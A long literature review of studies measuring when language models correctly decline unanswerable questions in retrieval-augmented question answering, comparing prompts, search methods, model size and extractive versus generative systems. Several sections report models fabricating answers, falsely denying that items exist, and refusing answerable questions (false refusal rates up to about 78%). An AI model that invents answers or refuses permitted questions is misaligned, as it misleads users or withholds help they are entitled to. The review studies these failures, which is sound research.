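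The mix of questions can therefore reverse the direction of the result, but a fall as large as Gemini's also requires a model that almost always abstains without passages.

### Similar results with passages, different results without them

Joren and colleagues also tested five models on the 115 difficult examples that people had labelled for sufficiency. When the context was insufficient, the models abstained on 50% to 73% of the questions, or 59% on average. When it was sufficient, they abstained on 2% to 11%. The 59% average is close to the 56.4% in the *Minecraft* test. The close match is partly luck, because the labelled set has only 52 insufficient examples, but the two studies' results do not appear to conflict.

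The two studies differ on what models do without retrieved passages. Thakur and colleagues' models attempted 90.6% of the answerable questions from memory, although their accuracy was only 24.3%. In Joren and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question in at least one dataset, identified in a figure caption as FreshQA. Joren and colleagues suggest that the dataset's time-sensitive questions may explain the frequent abstentions. Because the model already declined every question there, adding passages could not make it decline more often.

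The paper does not state which dataset each of the other percentages comes from. Claude's 52% abstention rate is also slightly too high to fit the paper's accuracy figures, which imply that Claude, when given passages, answered about 51% of HotpotQA questions correctly and more in the other two datasets. That leaves at most 49% for abstentions. The general pattern may well hold, but exactly how far Claude's abstention rate fell is uncertain.

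### How much the prompts explain

Part of the fall may also come from the instructions. In their main prompt with passages, Joren and colleagues ask for an accurate, concise answer that uses only the search results, and require the reply to end with "The answer is:". They do not mention declining. They print only one prompt without passages, the one for Mistral, and it tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain. If the larger models received similar prompts, adding passages also removed the instruction to abstain when uncertain.

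Thakur and colleagues' two prompts are more alike. Both tell the model to refuse if it lacks the answer. The prompt with passages allows the model to use either the passages or its own knowledge.

Under a stricter prompt from another benchmark, which allows answers only from the context, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the usual prompt. Many of these refusals of answerable questions were reasonable, because each model received only one passage, and it was the one the question came from in just 46% of the answerable cases. Even so, a change of wording can shift the abstention rate by more than the gap between the two studies' averages with passages.

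An instruction to decline does not always work. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of Wikipedia pages that did not include the page with the answer. The prompt told the model to say so if it could not find the answer in the context, but it gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of them showing the correct refusal, did not significantly improve the result. The figure may be somewhat too high, because Wikipedia often repeats a fact on several pages and some batches may have contained the answer. On Joren and colleagues' labelled examples, the same model answered 50% of the questions whose context was insufficient, so the instruction does not seem to have made it more cautious.

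### Whether newer models or premise denials explain the difference

No model appears in both studies, but the age of the models is unlikely to explain the different results. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, followed the same pattern as the newer models in the *Minecraft* test. Its correct abstention rate rose from 17.7% without passages to 73.7% with them.

The treatment of premise denials matters more. Thakur and colleagues also calculated the results under a lenient rule that counts a denial as an abstention. Under this rule, the abstention rate rises from 49.5% without passages to 70.2% with them, a gain of 21 points instead of 39. Almost half of the original gain therefore came from explicit abstentions replacing denials that the item exists, and the rest came from fewer attempted answers.

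Joren and colleagues' grading instructions put "I don't know" and "invalid question" in the same category, so their grader may have counted some premise denials as abstentions. That would raise the abstention rate without passages and make a fall more likely when passages are added. But even under the lenient rule, abstention increases significantly in 32 of the 40 *Minecraft* configurations, so the scoring cannot explain the whole disagreement.

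### Questions that no search can settle

A third study, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), found that search reduced abstention even on unanswerable questions. The researchers collected 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The other half are about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Nine models answered with and without a search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question.

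Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. Most of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell by more than 30 points to 27.5%. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, so the harm to abstention was small for most models.

This study also tested Llama 3.3 70B. With search, its abstention rate fell from 52.0% to 48.5%, whereas in the *Minecraft* test it rose by 56 points. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the questions, the search or the prompts.

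Differences between the questions may explain why retrieved passages make a model more willing to decline in some cases than in others. When a player asks about copper horse armor, the retrieved pages list every older kind, so it is apparent that copper is missing. A search for the capital of Georgia returns a page that names one, with no indication that the question was ambiguous.

Xie and colleagues found some support for this. A language model sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated that the question had none, for example by stating that something is unknown. Models abstained on 89% to 99% of questions when all of the sorted documents indicated that there was no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when all of them seemed to support one. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. The comparison was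 not controlled, and questions for which the search finds such documents may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind per question to the collection, average abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked them too low.

Prompts probably contributed as well. Telling six models that abstention was acceptable raised their average abstention rate with search from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Llama's abstention rate rose by 17 points. Xie and colleagues did not report results for this prompt without search, so it is unclear whether search would still have reduced abstention with it.

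Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. When GPT-4o-mini had just answered a series of answerable questions, it abstained less on an unanswerable one. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate stayed about the same or rose slightly. A benchmark that asks each question in a fresh conversation would not detect this effect.

### Correct answers from insufficient passages

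Models sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved passages are insufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues report that the leading models of 2024 did so for 35% to 62% of such questions. Their detailed results for Gemini, GPT and Claude range from 33.3% (Claude on FreshQA) to 61.4% (GPT on MuSiQue).

They examined these answers and found several reasons:

- **The model already knew the answer.** Joren and colleagues believe that this accounts for most of the cases, because the models also answered many of the questions without passages.
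- **The passages supplied part of the answer.** One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The context lists the film's actresses, and the model has to know the role.
- **A guess had a good chance.** Some questions need only a yes or no, or a choice between two bands.
- **The question was ambiguous.** The model happened to choose the interpretation that the answer key had in mind.
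- **The grading was wrong.** The software had mislabelled the context as insufficient or the answer as correct.

Parametric knowledge cannot be the only reason, since Joren and colleagues still found many correct answers after removing the questions a model could answer without passages. Partial information evidently helps, though an answer that supplies the missing fact from memory is still ungrounded.

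The rate also depends heavily on the questions. On the labelled examples with insufficient context, the five models answered only 8% to 23% of the questions correctly and 15% to 40% wrongly. A company whose documents contain facts that no model has seen in training should expect results closer to these than to the 35% to 62% from public datasets.

### The rise from 10.2% to 66.1%

Later work often cites a more alarming figure from the same research. Chen and colleagues, for example, credit Joren and colleagues with finding that the rate of wrong answers rises from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context, but they don't name a model. These numbers appear in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a blog post by Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who also co-wrote the original paper, but not in the paper's text or tables. They describe a single model, Google's Gemma.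 The version in the paper is Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters.

Gemma was an extreme case, and Joren and colleagues single it out for its difficulty in avoiding wrong answers when the context is insufficient. But the 66.1% is not typical even of Gemma. On the labelled examples with insufficient context, it gave wrong answers 34.6% of the time, compared with 40.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The two percentages also seem to cover different questions. The one without passages includes every question in a dataset, while the one for insufficient context includes only the questions whose passages fell short, which are probably harder on average. The rise therefore does not measure the effect of adding insufficient passages to a fixed set of questions, and it should not be generalized to all language models.

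### More searching and better searching

Thakur and colleagues found that models abstained correctly less often when they could retrieve more than five passages, even if the first five help them to recognise a missing answer. In their iterative version, the model first judges whether its passages are sufficient. If not, it writes up to five follow-up queries and receives up to five more passages, and it can do this twice. Correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, with significant decreases in 30 of the 40 configurations. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point.

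One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the wiki snapshot was taken. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature. It then claimed that players sometimes call the Magma Cube a Sulfur Cube and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes as the answer.

The extra text may be part of the reason. For 11 models, Thakur and colleagues also tried a single search that returned ten passages. Correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with the iterative version. Doubling the number of passages therefore lowered the rate by about 5 points, while repeated searching lowered it by about 12. The experiment does not show whether the rest of the drop comes from the follow-up queries, the still longer context or the step in which the model judges its passages.

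Improving a single search had a similar but weaker effect. In one version, a language model rewrote each question as three short queries, and another model then reordered the results by relevance. With both additions, average correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, with declines in all 12 models tested, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. But only 3 of the study's 60 single-model comparisons between search methods were statistically significant. And because all the models received the same passages, their agreement is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be.

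Plain keyword search produced the highest average abstention rate, 59.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on answerable questions, because weaker search gives a model less material for right answers as well as wrong ones. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, correctly abstained on 90.0% of unanswerable questions with keyword search, compared with 82.7% with the standard combination of two searches, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 64.4% with keyword search and 69.9% with the combination.

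The wording of the question can also cause the search to return misleading passages. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage that the opening scenario was based on but that did not contain the missing fact. Removing the scenarios raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, with increases for all ten models tested. This fits Yeh and Li's finding that related passages lead to more wrong answers than random ones. A test that uses short questions without scenarios may therefore overestimate how often a system abstains when users describe their situation first.

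### Size, release date and thinking

Larger models were more accurate in the *Minecraft* test but not detectably better at abstaining. Among 20 models with a published parameter count, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.60. The correlation between size and correct abstention was −0.24, which is not significantly different from zero. With only 20 models, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

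Release date was not significantly correlated with how often models declined under the strict rule either (−0.16 across all 27 models). Under the lenient rule, the correlation was 0.47 and significant. Newer models do decline more often, but many do so by denying that the item exists. Qwen3.5 and Command A declined almost equally often under the lenient rule, at 73.9% and 72.0%, while under the strict rule their rates were 35.1% and 69.7%.

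Thinking had a similar effect when the models had no passages, lowering correct abstention by 14 points on average, with significant decreases in 8 of 13 models. It turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. The average fall disappears under the lenient rule. Thinking therefore often replaced an admission of ignorance with a false claim, but did not make the models much more willing to answer. This may be because a model that reasons about an unfamiliar name recalls all the items it knows, finds no match and concludes that the named item is not real.

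With passages, the effect of thinking depended on the model. It raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average in the other seven models. Gemma 4 31B, one of the best models without thinking, fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. When Xie and colleagues increased the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o4-mini from the lowest setting to the highest, abstention fell only slightly, from 46.6% to 45.4%, while the cost per correct response almost tripled.

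None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Wilcox and colleagues tested two recent models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but without retrieved passages. The lack of an association with size or date is a reason not to assume that the newest models abstain reliably, though it does not show that they fail to.

### From 1% to 99%

Published failure rates on unanswerable questions cover almost the whole possible range. A test by Chen and colleagues is at the high end. They told 12 models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the 300 questions with insufficient passages.

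The 99.3% figure is for SmolLM2-135M, a tiny model that answered nearly everything. Among the larger models, the bigger one was not always more cautious. Qwen3 32B answered 48.7% of the insufficient cases, compared with 40.7% for Qwen3 14B, though it also refused fewer of the sufficient ones.

Four Qwen3 models were also in the *Minecraft* test, so a rough comparison is possible. The figures from that test are for five passages with thinking turned off.

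| | Abstained, answer missing: six mixed datasets | Abstained, answer missing: *Minecraft* | Abstained, answerable: six mixed datasets | Abstained, answerable: *Minecraft* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.7% | 50.7% | 16.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.3% | 52.3% | 11.7% | 1.0% |

Abstention rates on unanswerable questions are within about 7 points of each other, even though the questions and prompts were different. False refusal rates differ much more. Thakur and colleagues let the models answer from their own knowledge, which gave them less reason to refuse, while Chen and colleagues asked only about the documents. A developer could therefore see similar abstention rates with two prompts but many more false refusals with one of them.

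The low end of reported fabrication rates comes from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), which tested 35 models with publicly available weights. GLM 4.5 did best, fabricating answers 1.19% of the time with 32,000 tokens of documents. Other top models fabricated answers 5% to 7% of the time. Some did much worse, including DeepSeek V3, whose rate was almost 29% at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding). GLM 4.5's rate at that temperature was between 1.5% and 2%, so its 1.19% partly reflects a favourable setting.

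Roig's software fills a database with invented facts and uses templates to turn them into documents, which the model receives directly. The software has a record of every correct answer, so it doesn't need a language model as a judge. To test for fabrication, some questions ask about a person or thing that appears nowhere in the documents, and others ask for a detail that one document leaves out. A model can recognise the first kind from the missing name alone, but the second kind is a near-miss. The fabrication rate combines the two.

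This helps to explain why the rates are so low. GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller relative of the best model, fabricated answers to 3% to 6% of Roig's questions at a temperature of 0. In the *Minecraft* test, without thinking, it failed to abstain correctly on 42% of the unanswerable questions. Some of those failures were probably premise denials, which Roig's measure might not count as fabrications. But such a large difference for the same model suggests that the 1.19% rate reflects how easy the test is at least as much as how reliable the model is.

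Fabrication increased with the amount of text. The rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 tokens every model tested fabricated more than 10% of the time. Only 11 of the 35 models were tested at that length, and GLM 4.5 was not one of them, so the best rate at 200,000 tokens is not directly comparable with the 1.19%. But GLM 4.5's own overall accuracy also fell, from about 97% with 32,000 tokens to 87% with 128,000. Supplying whole documents to avoid search errors may therefore increase fabrication.

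## Extractive and generative systems tested side by side

A fair comparison of extractive and generative systems would use the same questions and passages for both, models of similar size and training, and some questions that the passages do not answer. No published test seems to meet all of these conditions, but several meet some.

### One pretrained model, two ways of answering

Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Choose Your QA Model Wisely*, came closest to changing only how the model answers. They used T5 and BART, two pretrained encoder-decoder models. In the generative version of each, the decoder wrote the answer token by token, as it normally does. The extractive version used the decoder's output to score possible start and end points for the answer in the passage, much as BERT does. Both versions of T5 had 223 million parameters, and both versions of BART had 406 million.

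Luo and colleagues trained the models on six datasets, either one at a time or all together. They then tested the models on the same six datasets and on six others from unfamiliar domains, such as biomedical articles and school textbooks. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Model and training | Familiar: extractive | Familiar: generative | Unfamiliar: extractive | Unfamiliar: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
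| T5, one dataset at a time | 79.1 | 81.0 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| T5, all six together | 79.9 | 81.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| BART, one dataset at a time | 77.3 | 70.2 | 59.2 | 53.5 |
| BART, all six together | 77.6 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 60.5 |

With T5, the generative version always scored 1 to 2 points higher than the extractive one. With BART, the extractive version led by 6 to 7 points after training on single datasets, but most of that lead disappeared when the models trained on all six. BART's decoder apparently needed more varied examples to learn to write answers. The choice of pretrained model and training data therefore mattered at least as much as whether the model extracted or generated its answers.

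Luo and colleagues also conclude that extractive systems cope better with unfamiliar domains. Their BART results are good evidence for this. BART's encoder alone, with 204 million parameters, scored 64.1 as an extractive system, while the generative version, with twice as many parameters, scored 60.5. For T5, the conclusion rests on comparing a larger extractive model (335 million parameters, 66.8) with the smaller generative one (63.7). When both versions were the same size, the generative one was slightly better.

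On the familiar datasets, extractive systems did better when the question and passage had fewer than 600 words in total, and generative systems did better above that. This may be because the extractive systems split long texts into windows and scored each window separately. But the longest passages came mainly from two trivia datasets, TriviaQA and SearchQA. A generative system may answer trivia questions from parametric knowledge, so its advantage may not be due to length alone.

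Extraction worked better on answers with unusual characters. T5's vocabulary lacks many of these characters, so the generative version turned "Katyń Museum" into "Katy Museum". On such answers from unfamiliar datasets, the generative version scored 59.3, compared with 85.2 for the larger extractive T5. Such answers made up only about 2% of the total, but the weakness could affect a document collection full of foreign names.

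Each of these questions had an answer that was a span in the passage, so the experiment compares how well extractive and generative systems find answers but doesn't test how well they abstain when there is none.

### Adding distracting passages

Caldas and de Souza (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what happens when a search returns more useless passages. They gave four extractive and nine generative models 300 questions based on news articles, along with passages that contained the answer and distracting passages that were on topic but lacked it. They raised the share of distracting passages from 0% to 80% and tested each model five times with different random mixtures.

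| Model | Kind | Accuracy, no distractors | Accuracy, 80% distractors | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Extractive | 74.3% | 37.7% | 37 |
| RoBERTa | Extractive | 83.9% | 53.3% | 31 |
| Llama 3 8B | Generative | 93.3% | 60.5% | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Generative | 95.3% | 80.4% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Generative | 88.4% | 45.6% | 43 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 95.8% | 81.5% | 14 |

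The extractive models lost 31 to 37 points, while the generative ones lost 14 to 43. GPT-3.5 Turbo started above RoBERTa and finished below it. The best generative models were clearly more accurate than any extractive one, but also far larger. The RoBERTa model tested here has 560 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for the larger Llama.

Caldas and de Souza conclude that small extractive models can replace generative ones if the search is accurate enough. The extractive model RoBERTa took 0.23 seconds per question on one graphics processor, while the generative model Llama 3 8B took 5.28 seconds. But even without distractors, RoBERTa made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-4o.

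The test provides little evidence about unanswerable questions, because the mixture always included passages with the answer. The prompt called for "the most accurate and concise answer" and gave no option to decline. An error could be an invented answer, a span copied from a distractor, an empty output or a refusal, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between them.

Other choices also affect the comparison:

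- **Short contexts.** Some models could take only 1,500 tokens, so Caldas and de Souza applied this limit to all of them. If the software simply cut off longer texts, some questions may have lost their only supporting passage. The limit also rules out long texts, on which Luo and colleagues found generative systems stronger.
- **A rule that favours long answers.** A reply counted as correct if it contained all the required strings, whatever else it said. On F1, which penalises extra words, the extractive models scored higher than the generative ones when there were few distractors.
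- **Possible answers from memory.** The news articles may have been in the training data of some generative models. Caldas and de Souza acknowledge this possibility, which would make those models appear better at ignoring distractors than they are.

Caldas and de Souza's faithfulness scores are also misleading for extractive systems. The scores fell from about 0.80 to 0.50 as distractors increased, even though every extracted span still came from the passages. The benchmark has no full reference answers, so Caldas and de Souza used GPT-4o's replies as references. The scores partly reflect agreement with GPT-4o as well as support from the passages.

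### The same unanswerable questions

Finding an answer among distractors is a different skill from noticing that there is none. The most direct comparison of extractive and generative systems on the second skill is *Question: How do Large Language Models perform on the Question Answering tasks?* (Fischer, Fürst and colleagues, 2024), which uses the SQuAD 2.0 development set. The set has 5,928 answerable questions and 5,945 unanswerable ones written to resemble answerable ones.

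Three small models trained on SQuAD 2.0 returned a span of the text, or nothing if the estimated probability of "no answer" passed a threshold. One of them, Flan-T5, normally generates text but was used here as an extractive system. Six general-purpose language models received a prompt with one worked example and instructions to quote the answer exactly, or to reply "unanswerable" if the text did not contain it. The table shows all three extractive models and four of the six generative ones.

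| Model | Kind | F1 on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Extractive | 81.4 | 83.5% |
| DistilBERT | Extractive | 68.1 | 72.2% |
| Flan-T5 | Extractive | 72.4 | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Generative | 65.8 | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 70.0 | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative | 80.8 | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Generative | 55.3 | 1.3% |

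The best generative model and the best extractive model declined about equally often, but the generative models varied far more. Llama 3.1 8B and RoBERTa had almost the same F1 on answerable questions, yet Llama failed to decline 86% of the unanswerable ones, while RoBERTa failed on 17%.

Strict scoring made the generative models look worse than they were. A reply counted as an abstention only if it matched the required word after light clean-up. The Llama models sometimes explained why a question had no answer, and these replies scored zero even though they were correct.

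The extractive models also had the advantage of training on questions written in the same way as the test questions, and Fischer and colleagues chose their thresholds using the test set. That advantage may not hold outside SQuAD 2.0, since Tran and Kretchmar's similar models abstained much less often on more natural unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 70B beat all three small models on three of five other datasets, but Fischer and colleagues give only overall scores for the five, not abstention rates.

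*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) comes close to testing whether copying itself helps a model to decline. It compares language models with and without software that forces them to copy their evidence exactly, and the models could reply "No answer" in both cases. With several passages, Llama 3.1 classified questions as answerable or unanswerable with 83.2% accuracy either way, and the other models' results also barely changed. This is expected because the software constrains the wording of a quotation only after the model has decided to give one.

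An extractive system can also answer too readily if its designer values completeness. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested a RoBERTa model that looks for particular clauses in contracts. It returned text for 1,335 (45.4%) of 2,938 questions that had no marked answer. The threshold for returning text was meant to recover 90% of the marked clauses but recovered 82.2% in the test. A lawyer may prefer extra text to a missed clause, but the result shows that a system able to return nothing won't necessarily do so when no answer is marked.

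### Medical questions and hidden abstention rates

The unanswerable questions in RadQA, a dataset of radiology reports, arose more naturally than the artificial ones in SQuAD 2.0, because doctors wrote RadQA's questions from the referral without seeing the report. About a quarter of the test questions had no answer.

*Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Al Nahian and Kavuluru, 2024) compared extractive BERT models with generative T5 models on this dataset. The best BERT model had an F1 of 63.6, and T5-large, with more than twice as many parameters, had 71.1. Their exact-match scores were nearly equal, at 49.4% and 49.9%. T5's higher F1 probably came from more partly right answers rather than better abstention, because a correct abstention adds the same amount to both measures.

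Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, show that models with similar overall F1 can differ in when they abstain. They told 13 recent language models to copy a span from the report or decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had nearly the same F1, 71.7 and 71.0, while Sonnet answered 11.7% of the unanswerable questions and Maverick answered 22.7%. But Sonnet falsely refused 12.8% of the answerable questions, compared with 6.1% for Maverick.

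Each of the 13 models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the unanswerable questions. These rates are much lower than GPT-4 Turbo's on SQuAD 2.0, though the questions and scoring were different. The extractive BERT models have no comparable figure because the earlier work on RadQA reports only overall scores.

Sinha and McDonald also added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, which made 12 of the 13 models refuse more of the answerable questions. Together, the models withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions and gave only 55 fewer false answers. Three-quarters of those withdrawn answers had an F1 of at least 0.5. The example made the models more cautious but not much better at recognising when to abstain.

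All of these comparisons use questions about a document on the right subject. There appears to be no published test of both kinds of system on the same out-of-scope questions. Simple word overlap already detects most out-of-scope questions, so the two kinds of system may differ less on them than on near-misses, but this is a guess.

### Answers that no single span contains

An extractive system may have to abstain or return a poor answer even when the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Suppose a page lists 5 points for iron horse armor and 7 for gold. The answer to "How many more points does gold give?" is 2, but "2" may not appear on the page. The answer to "Is gold stronger than iron?" is yes, but the page does not state this. An extractive system can return both figures and leave the user to compare them. A test with "2" or "yes" as the correct answer would count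 this as wrong, and would count an empty output as a false refusal.

Hospitals that report data on stroke care fill in forms that ask for yes/no answers, dates, numbers and choices from a list. To produce these answers, Lanz, Datseris and colleagues (*Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, 2026) used an extractive model to find the evidence in a patient's report and a generative model to turn it into a form answer. Given the right evidence, the generative model was correct 95% of the time. For questions whose answer depended on evidence in the report, the whole process was correct 77% of the time, and finding the evidence was the main source of error.

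Models that can write "yes" or "no" may also do so when they should abstain. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024), all the generative models tested were reluctant to abstain on yes/no questions. Two of them abstained much more readily when the prompt no longer asked for a yes or no, so the instruction itself may have pushed them to choose.

Longer answers raise another difficulty, and *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset to test it. The dataset contains 4,946 questions that people typed into Google, with passages from Wikipedia. For each answerable question, annotators selected the relevant sentences from a passage and combined them into a short answer. These answers average 57 words, about a third the length of the passages.

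One question is about the story of "call of duty zombie". The reference answer combines the passage's first sentence, about the game's setting in 2065, with its last, about a mode in which zombies replace all the enemies. A single span containing both facts would have to cover nearly the whole passage, including irrelevant details about cooperative play and level design.

About 94% of the words in the reference answers still appear in the passage in the same order. A system that returns several spans could supply most of the content, but someone would still have to connect them. The problem is harder in ASQA, a related dataset of ambiguous questions, because its answers combine facts from several passages.

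Extra text is a particular risk for a system that cannot rewrite. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a related trade-off between two ways of correcting the same 916 generated answers. One could insert a sentence from the source, and the other could also write a correction. According to two of three judging models, written corrections left slightly more hallucinations. But in one case the copying method replaced a claim about ambiance with an accurate but irrelevant sentence about the menu.

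*CLAPNQ* also tests whether systems decline to answer. Each unanswerable question comes with a random passage from a Wikipedia page on the subject. The table shows results from the test set and the average length of answers to answerable questions.

| System | Declined, one supplied passage | Declined, three retrieved passages | Answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 91.5% | – | 56 |
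| Flan-T5-Large, trained on *CLAPNQ* | 86.8% | 45.9% | 351 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 20.2% | 375 |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% | – | 797 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.3% | 9.3% | 411 |
| Whole passage, copied | 0% | – | 1,039 |

All but the last of these systems are generative, so the gap between 16% and 92% cannot come from the difference between extraction and generation. The Flan-T5 models had already been trained on Natural Questions, the source of *CLAPNQ*'s questions. Without further training, they declined often but gave answers far too short to be complete. Training on *CLAPNQ* taught the smaller one to write answers of a suitable length while still declining most unanswerable questions. The last row shows the simplest possible extractive system, whose output includes almost everything the user needs but which never declines. Rosenthal and colleagues did not test a system that selects spans.

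Retrieved passages lowered the trained model's abstention rate from 87% to 46%. Some of this drop may be legitimate, because the search could find an answer that the single passage lacked. Annotators checked ten unanswerable questions and found a relevant passage among the retrieved ones for five of them. Training on retrieved passages raised the abstention rate to 81–85%, but the model then answered only a little more than half of the answerable questions.

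### When declining more often pays off

Whether a system should decline more often depends on how much harm an error does. For example, two hypothetical systems might each receive 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions.

| | Generative | Extractive |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 76 | 56 |
| Answerable: wrong | 4 | 6 |
| Answerable: declined | 0 | 18 |
| Unanswerable: answered | 10 fabrications | 3 wrong spans |
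| Unanswerable: declined | 10 | 17 |
| Coverage | 90% | 65% |
| Accuracy when answering | 76/90 = 84% | 56/65 = 86% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate when they answer, but the generative one gives 20 more correct answers and 5 more wrong ones. With a penalty of *k* points for each wrong answer, their total scores are

generative: 76 − 14*k*

extractive: 56 − 9*k*

The scores are equal when 20 = 5*k*, which gives a penalty of *k* = 4 and a score of 20 for both systems. The generative system is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than the credit for four correct answers, and the extractive system is better if it is more.

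| Penalty | Generative | Extractive |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 62 | 47 |
| *k* = 4 | 20 | 20 |
| *k* = 6 | −8 | 2 |
| *k* = 9 | −50 | −25 |

At *k* = 9, both systems do worse than one that always declines to answer, which scores 0. The extractive system is the best of the three options only for penalties between 4 and about 6.2. At higher penalties, neither system is good enough to use without a further safeguard.

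The break-even point also depends heavily on how many questions are unanswerable. If each system keeps the same rates on both kinds of question, the results are:

| Share of unanswerable questions | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 0.8 |

If fewer than about 7% of questions are unanswerable, the generative system gives fewer wrong answers as well as more correct ones, so it is better whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. An organisation therefore needs to know how often its users ask unanswerable questions before choosing between the two systems.

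The generative system's fabrication rate matters just as much. If it fabricated answers to 5 of the 20 unanswerable questions instead of 10, both systems would give 9 wrong answers, and the generative one would again be better at any penalty for wrong answers. Eleven of the 13 language models that Sinha and McDonald tested answered fewer than 25% of the unanswerable questions, but they also refused 6% to 20% of the answerable ones.

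## Systems that mix quotation with written text

An extractive system can only quote its sources, so it cannot state a conclusion that no passage contains. A generative system can, but it may also state conclusions that the passages don't support. Some systems combine the two methods by quoting part of the answer and writing the rest. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines five points between copying and free writing, and measures what readers gain and lose at each.

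### Five points between copying and free writing

Each definition relates a sentence of the answer, *u*, to the set of source quotations the sentence cites, *Q*. Suppose the passages contain "Iron horse armor gives 5 points" and "Golden horse armor gives 7 points", and a player asks whether gold is better than iron.

| Point | Relation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | *u* is itself a quotation | "Iron horse armor gives 5 points." "Golden horse armor gives 7 points." |
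| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains every quotation in quotation marks | According to the wiki, "Iron horse armor gives 5 points" and "Golden horse armor gives 7 points". |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | Iron horse armor is worth 5 points, and the golden kind is worth 7. |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | Yes, golden horse armor gives 2 more points than iron. |
| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited claims in *u* | Yes, golden horse armor gives 2 more points than iron, and players can find it in chests. |

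The double arrow means that the sentence and its quotations convey the same information. The single arrow means that the sentence follows from the quotations but may leave something out. For example, a reader can't work out the values 5 and 7 from "2 more points". An abstractive sentence may also add unsourced claims, such as the one about chests.

Like faithfulness scores, all five definitions compare the answer with its sources and not with the question.

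### What readers gained and lost

Worledge and colleagues built a system for each point. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from the source passages, then revised it into the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions, so all of them drew on the same quotations. The two other systems were Google's Gemini app and one in which GPT-4 answered without any passages and Google's Vertex software then looked for supporting sources.

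The 31 annotators rated answers to 480 questions of four kinds: Google searches, Google searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several passages, and medical questions. As answers became more abstractive, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and annotators took up to three times as long to check a sentence.

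The 200% rise in usefulness is hard to interpret. Annotators rated usefulness from 1 to 3, so the average could triple only if every answer went from the lowest rating to the highest. Worledge and colleagues probably rescaled the ratings before calculating the percentage. The ratings also measure how useful an answer seemed, not whether it was correct.

The fall in citation has more to do with when the system found its sources than with how freely it wrote. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts of sentences not fully supported by their citations.

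| System | Average length in words | Sentences fully supported by their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% |
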